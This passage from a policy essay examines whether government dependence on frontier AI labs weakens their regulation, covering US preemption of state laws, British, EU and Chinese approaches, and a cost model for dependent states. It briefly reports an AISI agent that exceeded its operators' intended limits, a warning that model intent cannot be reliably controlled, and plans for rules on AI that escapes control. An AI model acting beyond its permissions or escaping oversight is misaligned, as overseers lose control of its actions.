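A supporter of deregulation could draw the opposite conclusion from those numbers. If America is only slightly ahead, even a short delay could erase its lead. Abiri would reply that a lead so easily lost isn't worth a permanent reduction in safety. His evidence that good rules don't hold back innovation is less direct because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental regulation.

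Fear of China explains the timing of federal policy better than military dependence does. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and the House approved the moratorium on state AI laws that May. The military was using some of the labs' models by then, but much less than in 2026. Fear of China could also explain the policy even if the government had bought nothing from the labs.

But judging by its chip policy, the administration doesn't seem preoccupied with China's progress. In December 2025, the month of the executive order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues report. An official could believe that such sales keep Chinese developers tied to American hardware. Still, chips that help train Chinese models seem likely to narrow the gap with American ones more than a California reporting rule would.

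People who oppose regulation for other reasons may also find China a convenient argument. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington who favor AI regulation change their position when he brings up China. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before Trump's second term, cites this as evidence that the argument works. Andreessen has invested heavily in technology companies and may overstate his persuasiveness, but lobbyists are unlikely to keep using an argument that fails.

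### Patronage

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes a more deliberate relationship between the companies and the state. In its account, the idea of a race with China brings American AI firms government support, protects them from regulation and makes them seem too important to fail. In return, the administration expects them to serve national goals, especially in defense.

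The institute traces the use of the race with China as an argument against regulating technology companies back to the mid-2010s. Opponents of a federal privacy law, of antitrust reforms in 2022 and of an AI accountability bill all made this argument. The institute argues that the government now also helps the leading firms through investment, subsidies and export policy. That help began under Biden, whose administration attached conditions such as security measures. Trump dropped those conditions and brought technology investors and executives into government.

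In this explanation, military contracts play a part but are not the cause. They are one benefit the government hands out, and relief from state law is another. OpenAI asked for both in the same document. The explanation also fits Nvidia, which won permission to sell chips in China after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump.

The view that preemption rewards labs for cooperating on defense fits the treatment of Anthropic less neatly. A government that gives benefits in return for cooperation might well punish a lab that refuses a contract term. But if it wanted to reward only loyal companies, it would prefer a benefit it could withhold from the others. Preemption would benefit Anthropic as much as any other lab, and the administration kept pursuing it throughout its dispute with the company.

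### Party ideology and money

Trump's order is openly ideological. He complained that state laws force companies to build bias into their models and promised a "minimally burdensome" national standard. His dislike of regulation would probably have led him to seek preemption of state laws even if AI labs had no Pentagon contracts.

Not all Republicans support overriding state AI laws, however. The Republican-controlled U.S. Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed a frontier safety bill, HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent before the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill then died in the state Senate.

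Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, with 69.5 percent of the vote. That month he joined 202 other lawmakers from 42 states in opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children, and to leave national and international risks to the federal government (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The disagreement is therefore partly about power that state politicians would lose to the White House.

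The White House wrote to Utah on February 12, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its contract. Fiefia's bill would have placed its heaviest duties on developers that earn at least $500 million a year, which includes Anthropic. The administration was therefore trying to spare Anthropic a state safety law in the same month that it declared the company a danger to military systems. General opposition to regulation explains this better than a wish to protect valued suppliers.

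Lobbying money may have strengthened that opposition. Responsible Statecraft reported that Meta had spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. That spending came before the current campaign for preemption and isn't evidence of what persuaded Trump or any member of Congress in 2025.

The industry's defeats suggest that money alone has limited influence. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Lobbyists have done better when they had an ally in the White House. An NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues found that AI and data centers weighed heavily on more than half of voters in November, which makes it riskier for politicians to side with the companies.

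### Where the Pentagon appears

In both AT&T cases and the Qualcomm case, the Pentagon told prosecutors or a court what it feared losing. Trump's order on state AI laws includes no such warning. He assigned tasks to the Justice and Commerce Departments, two independent commissions and his advisers on AI, science, economics and law, but none to the defense secretary, and he didn't mention the armed forces.

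The Pentagon may have privately supported preemption, but it had little to fear from the state laws that were in force or close to passing. Those laws mostly require labs to produce documents and file reports, which doesn't stop them from supplying the military. Dependence on the labs should make officials resist rules that could cut off their access to a model, but the administration has fought much milder rules.

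The Senate, which votes on the Pentagon's funding, rejected the moratorium on state AI laws 99–1 in July 2025. Five months later, Trump tried to achieve much the same thing by executive order. The military's need for the labs had grown somewhat in between, since the four contracts were new, but not nearly enough to explain why the president campaigned against state laws after the Senate had voted to leave them alone.

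### What the states did

No state buys AI models to fight wars, and several have passed the kind of safety law that Congress hasn't. California was the first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model at release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

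New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has since followed with its own frontier safety legislation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane describes the three states as moving toward a common baseline and calls this "reverse federalism".

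These laws are modest. California and New York require labs to explain how they will manage dangers, and can fine them for failing to publish or report. Neither requires a lab to get a state license before releasing a model. The federal government went much further in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. It has been less willing than the states to write general rules but more willing to act suddenly against one company.

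The contrast fits the dependence view, but party politics could explain it equally well. Democrats governed all three states when the laws were passed, and Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. Labs also supported some of the state bills, so legislators didn't always have to overcome industry opposition. OpenAI publicly supports SB 53. A state law that OpenAI helped to strengthen is a weak test of whether politicians will regulate a company against its wishes.

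California does depend on the labs economically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there and bring it jobs and tax revenue, and Abiri quotes Anthropic's warning that American developers might have to move abroad if the country didn't meet their energy needs. If any kind of dependence were enough to make a government lenient, California should have been among the last to act. Perhaps economic dependence puts less pressure on a government than military dependence, because companies seldom move their headquarters over a reporting rule, while losing a model during a war would be a more immediate problem.

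Utah would be a better test of the political explanation. Its Republican legislature has no more military need for the labs than California's. HB 286 resembles the California law, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and it failed after the White House intervened. Fiefia told the December panel that he would bring the proposal back in the coming session. If it passes, a state led by the president's party will have adopted the kind of rule his administration opposes.

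## Britain, the European Union and China

National governments, unlike American states, have armed forces to equip. They differ in how much they rely on frontier labs and how much power they have over the labs. Britain's testers know the most advanced models well, but most of those models come from American companies. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while each member state buys its own weapons. China has its own labs, and its government can give them orders.

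If dependence weakens regulation, the governments that rely most on the labs should regulate them least. This is hard to test because the EU and China wrote their main rules before their armed forces had much use for language models, so those rules aren't evidence of how a government behaves once it needs a supplier.

### Britain's testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and to leave bias and freedom of speech to others. They also told it to work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

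On the day of the renaming, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. It reached similar agreements with OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. The agreements aimed to promote growth and improve services, and included cooperation on safety research, but they were statements of intent and imposed no safety rules.

AISI has about eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Several of its findings from 2026 are public. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister cited its tests of the longest cyber task a model can reliably complete (Narayan, 2026). That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Doubling every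 five months would raise a one-hour limit to about five hours in a year.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper from the University of Surrey, summarizes the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models are capable of rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

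AISI has had an accident of its own, in which an agent with internet access went beyond what its operators intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The next day Burnham repeated the institute's broader warning to a committee of senior MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would seek an international agreement on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

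### Knowledge without legal power

AISI therefore has the prime minister's attention. But it has no statutory power, and labs deal with it voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. British regulators cannot test a model before its release or block the release of a dangerous one. Existing laws apply mostly to whoever uses a system, so a hospital that buys a faulty chatbot may bear more legal responsibility than the company that built it.

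Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the bill would impose heavier duties on riskier systems, create an independent oversight body and prohibit some uses outright. The prohibitions would extend to developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with the details left to a public consultation. Most of the report, however, is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to seek redress, and its case for legislation rests much more on these issues than on AISI's tests.

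Alongside AISI's work, Narayan listed £115 million in new spending from the Defence Investment Plan for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The November budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and defending public services. Britain is using some of its defense money to protect civilians from AI, which supports the argument that military planners have their own reasons to care about safety. But the money mostly helps Britain find dangers and recover from accidents, and doesn't require labs to prevent them.

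The closest thing to new law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centers and outside IT providers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In October ministers promised amendments on AI systems that escape control, including near-miss reporting (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

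Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in that announcement. She told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the reporting duty might apply only to victims. In that case, if a lab's agent broke into a water company's network, the water company would have to report it but the lab would not, whereas California's law puts the duty on the lab.

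Three years of testing have not led to any binding duty on frontier labs in Britain. This is evidence against the assumption that officials who understand the models will regulate them. It is weaker evidence about whether buying from labs makes governments less willing to regulate them, because AISI, like CAISI, got its access through testing agreements rather than as a customer.

### Why ministers have waited

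The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. A witness told the human rights inquiry that the consultation on the bill had been delayed again, and that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript. British press reports in February 2025 attributed an earlier delay partly to the government's wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Ministers have publicly given other reasons.

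| Date in 2026 | Reason for relying on existing law |
|---|---|
| September 7 | Known security measures would almost certainly have prevented the summer's accidents |
| Late September | Britain lacks the power supply and data centers to build superintelligence, and copyright law forbids it anyway |
| November 20 | Specialist regulators already cover AI |
| November 30 | Countries should agree on international principles first |

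Narayan's argument about the accidents can just as easily support a law. If labs could have prevented the accidents with familiar precautions but didn't take them, that is a reason to require them.

His argument about superintelligence, made at the Labour Party conference, was weaker. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister was "overstating the position" on copyright. A developer who copies protected work without permission risks a civil suit from the owner, which is different from a ban on training. The argument also leaves out imports. British hospitals and banks can use a model trained in Texas, so restrictions on training in Britain do little to protect them.

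The November 20 reply said existing specialist regulators should continue to oversee AI (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The privacy regulator had already taken a similar view, telling the committee that it did not think AI's challenges to data protection were insurmountable under current law. Current law may be enough for personal data, but no specialist regulator can stop the release of a model that is good at hacking, so the reply doesn't address the dangers AISI was studying.

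Burnham's plan to seek international agreement first is easier to defend, because a lab can move or sell elsewhere if one country acts alone. He hopes for a deal at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments may have to act before then. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". If the British government waits for everyone to agree, it lets Washington decide when Britain can start regulating.

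Ministers have not publicly argued that a bill would deprive the armed forces of a model they need. Little is known about how heavily British forces rely on frontier labs, so military dependence may have influenced ministers in private. But when Narayan spoke about dependence in October, he treated it as a reason to regulate. He said that if the state cannot control technology developed abroad, neither can the people it represents, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

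### When Washington interrupted British testing

By then AISI had learned that its access to new American models was fragile. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

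AISI had already told Parliament that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had given only to American organizations. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The pause was short. Washington had dropped its request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan said AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident the access would last, but added that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent their access is (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

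A British law would have been of limited help. Parliament could require labs to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, so that AISI would rely less on their goodwill. But Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain. And if a lab did want to sell a model there but the US government prohibited it from sharing the model, the lab would probably obey and delay the British release.

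If British ministers held back a bill to protect AISI's testing access, the dependence view would apply here in a slightly different form, because officials would fear losing information rather than a weapon. The press reports from 2025 suggest that American opinion mattered, but they don't show that ministers were protecting testing access. Neither government has announced any British promise in return for the October reversal.

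### The Commission regulates, the member states buy weapons

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

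These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, more than seven times the most a lab could receive under its July 2025 Pentagon contract.

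EU negotiators agreed on these powers in December 2023, before the Commission had opened the AI Office that now uses them. Britain built its expertise first and still has no equivalent law. This suggests that a government doesn't need a large testing staff before it legislates, though it may need one to enforce the law well.

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If an army lent its image-analysis system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would cover the police use. A developer that sells a model to the public also has to follow the Act's rules on general-purpose models, even if an army has its own copy.

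This exemption may make civilian regulation easier. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a commercial model, an army running a separate military version on its own servers could probably keep using it, so the defense ministry would have less reason to oppose the order. But because of the exemption, the Act does not protect soldiers or civilians when a purely military system fails.

The Commission also has no army. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so a defense minister who wanted to spare a supplier would have to persuade officials in Brussels who don't answer to her. Likewise, the Pentagon could not order the Federal Trade Commission to drop its case against Qualcomm. But member states vote on EU legislation, and a government can weaken a rule at that stage.

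### Mistral and the French armed forces

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, instead of binding rules under the EU's AI Act. Mistral, the leading French AI lab, was then less than a year old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was among its advisers and shareholders. EU negotiators kept binding rules but reserved the heaviest duties for the most powerful models and exempted smaller open models from some of the paperwork. A few days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

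Mistral's defense work came afterward.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on binding rules |
| February 2025 | Mistral announces a partnership with Helsing, a German defense company |
| July 2025 | Mistral's chief executive joins other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act |
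| January 2026 | The French armed forces ministry announces a framework agreement for Mistral's models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

France was therefore lobbying for Mistral more than two years before the ministry announced its agreement. It wanted a French company that could compete with the Americans, and Germany had a similar interest in its own lab, Aleph Alpha. French officials could not have feared losing a military product they did not yet rely on. They may have expected Mistral to become useful to the military later, but Macron's public argument was about industry.

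The 2025 letter requesting a pause is harder to interpret. Mistral, which had a defense partner by then, and Airbus, which makes military aircraft, both supported it. But the letter was mainly about competitiveness, and many of its other supporters had little to do with defense. Mistral also agreed that month to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, so it was not refusing to be regulated.

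France now has a stronger military reason to protect Mistral than it did in 2023. After the United States cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. A large fine could also hurt Mistral much more than OpenAI if Mistral had to cut research to pay it. A French request that the Commission treat Mistral leniently would be good evidence for the dependence view. At the start of December, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, so its enforcement record was too short to settle the question.

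### China's rules for its own suppliers

The Chinese military also draws on private AI companies. The government promotes "military-civil fusion", a policy of using commercial technology for defense. In procurement notices from 2025, military bodies sought systems built on models from DeepSeek, a private lab.

Beijing regulates these companies anyway. Since August 2023, binding rules have governed the output of generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

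China's 2023 rules protect personal data and forbid discrimination, but they also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might undermine the state. A model could answer political questions acceptably and still be dangerously good at hacking. The rules don't apply to organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they don't cover most military work.

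China's example shows that a state can depend on private companies for military technology and still impose binding rules on them. But the Communist Party's power over the companies didn't come from buying their products. In 2021 regulators ordered the ride-hailing company Didi off Chinese app stores within days of its New York share listing, which they could do whether or not the military was a customer. China's military and its civilian regulators rarely settle their disagreements in public, so the example offers little evidence of how they do it.

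### The price of regulating a foreign supplier

Most governments have neither China's control over its labs nor a market as large as the EU's. Woodward and Rogoyski call these governments "dependent states" and argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense. Britain, for example, plans to expand projects in which frontier AI has already helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. If a lab withdrew its models, British defenders would lose access to them, while attackers might still have the models they use.

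A government in this position may worry that a new safety rule will drive a lab away. In the earlier worked example, excluding a supplier was worthwhile if the harm prevented (*H*) was greater than the monthly cost of losing it (*c*) times the months of delay (*T*). A safety rule doesn't exclude anyone. It only makes losing the supplier more likely, so if it adds *p* to the probability, it is worthwhile when:

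*H* > *p* × *c* × *T*

Suppose losing the lab would do 60 units of harm, the chance of that is already 10 percent, and a rule would prevent 12 units of harm. The rule is still worth having if it raises the chance to 25 percent, which adds 9 units of expected harm, but not if it raises the chance to 40 percent, which adds 18.

Leniency can't remove the original 10 percent, because the lab's home government may cut off access for reasons of its own. Allied users lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 even though their governments had done nothing to the company. A dependent state that gives up safety rules to keep a supplier may still lose it.

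The added risk can also be small. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI then gave users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training, added an age check, and restored access within about a month. Italy had no comparable product of its own, but it was part of a large market that OpenAI wanted. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few Italian institutions relied on it. The same order would be much harder to give now if hospitals or the army used the model every day.

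Woodward and Rogoyski recommend ways to reduce the harm from losing access, such as negotiating guarantees, running models on domestic servers and sharing computing power with neighbors. Each of these lowers *c* or *T*, so a government that follows their advice could also adopt stricter rules at less risk. They compare the problem to satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally, could deny access to GPS in a crisis.

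Copying that approach with frontier models would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski say that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Even at the lower rate, a country that matched the leaders' spending today would have to spend 32 times as much in five years to keep up.

Open models are a cheaper backup, since nobody can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers. However, the open model Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on AISI's tests. Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict later versions, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.
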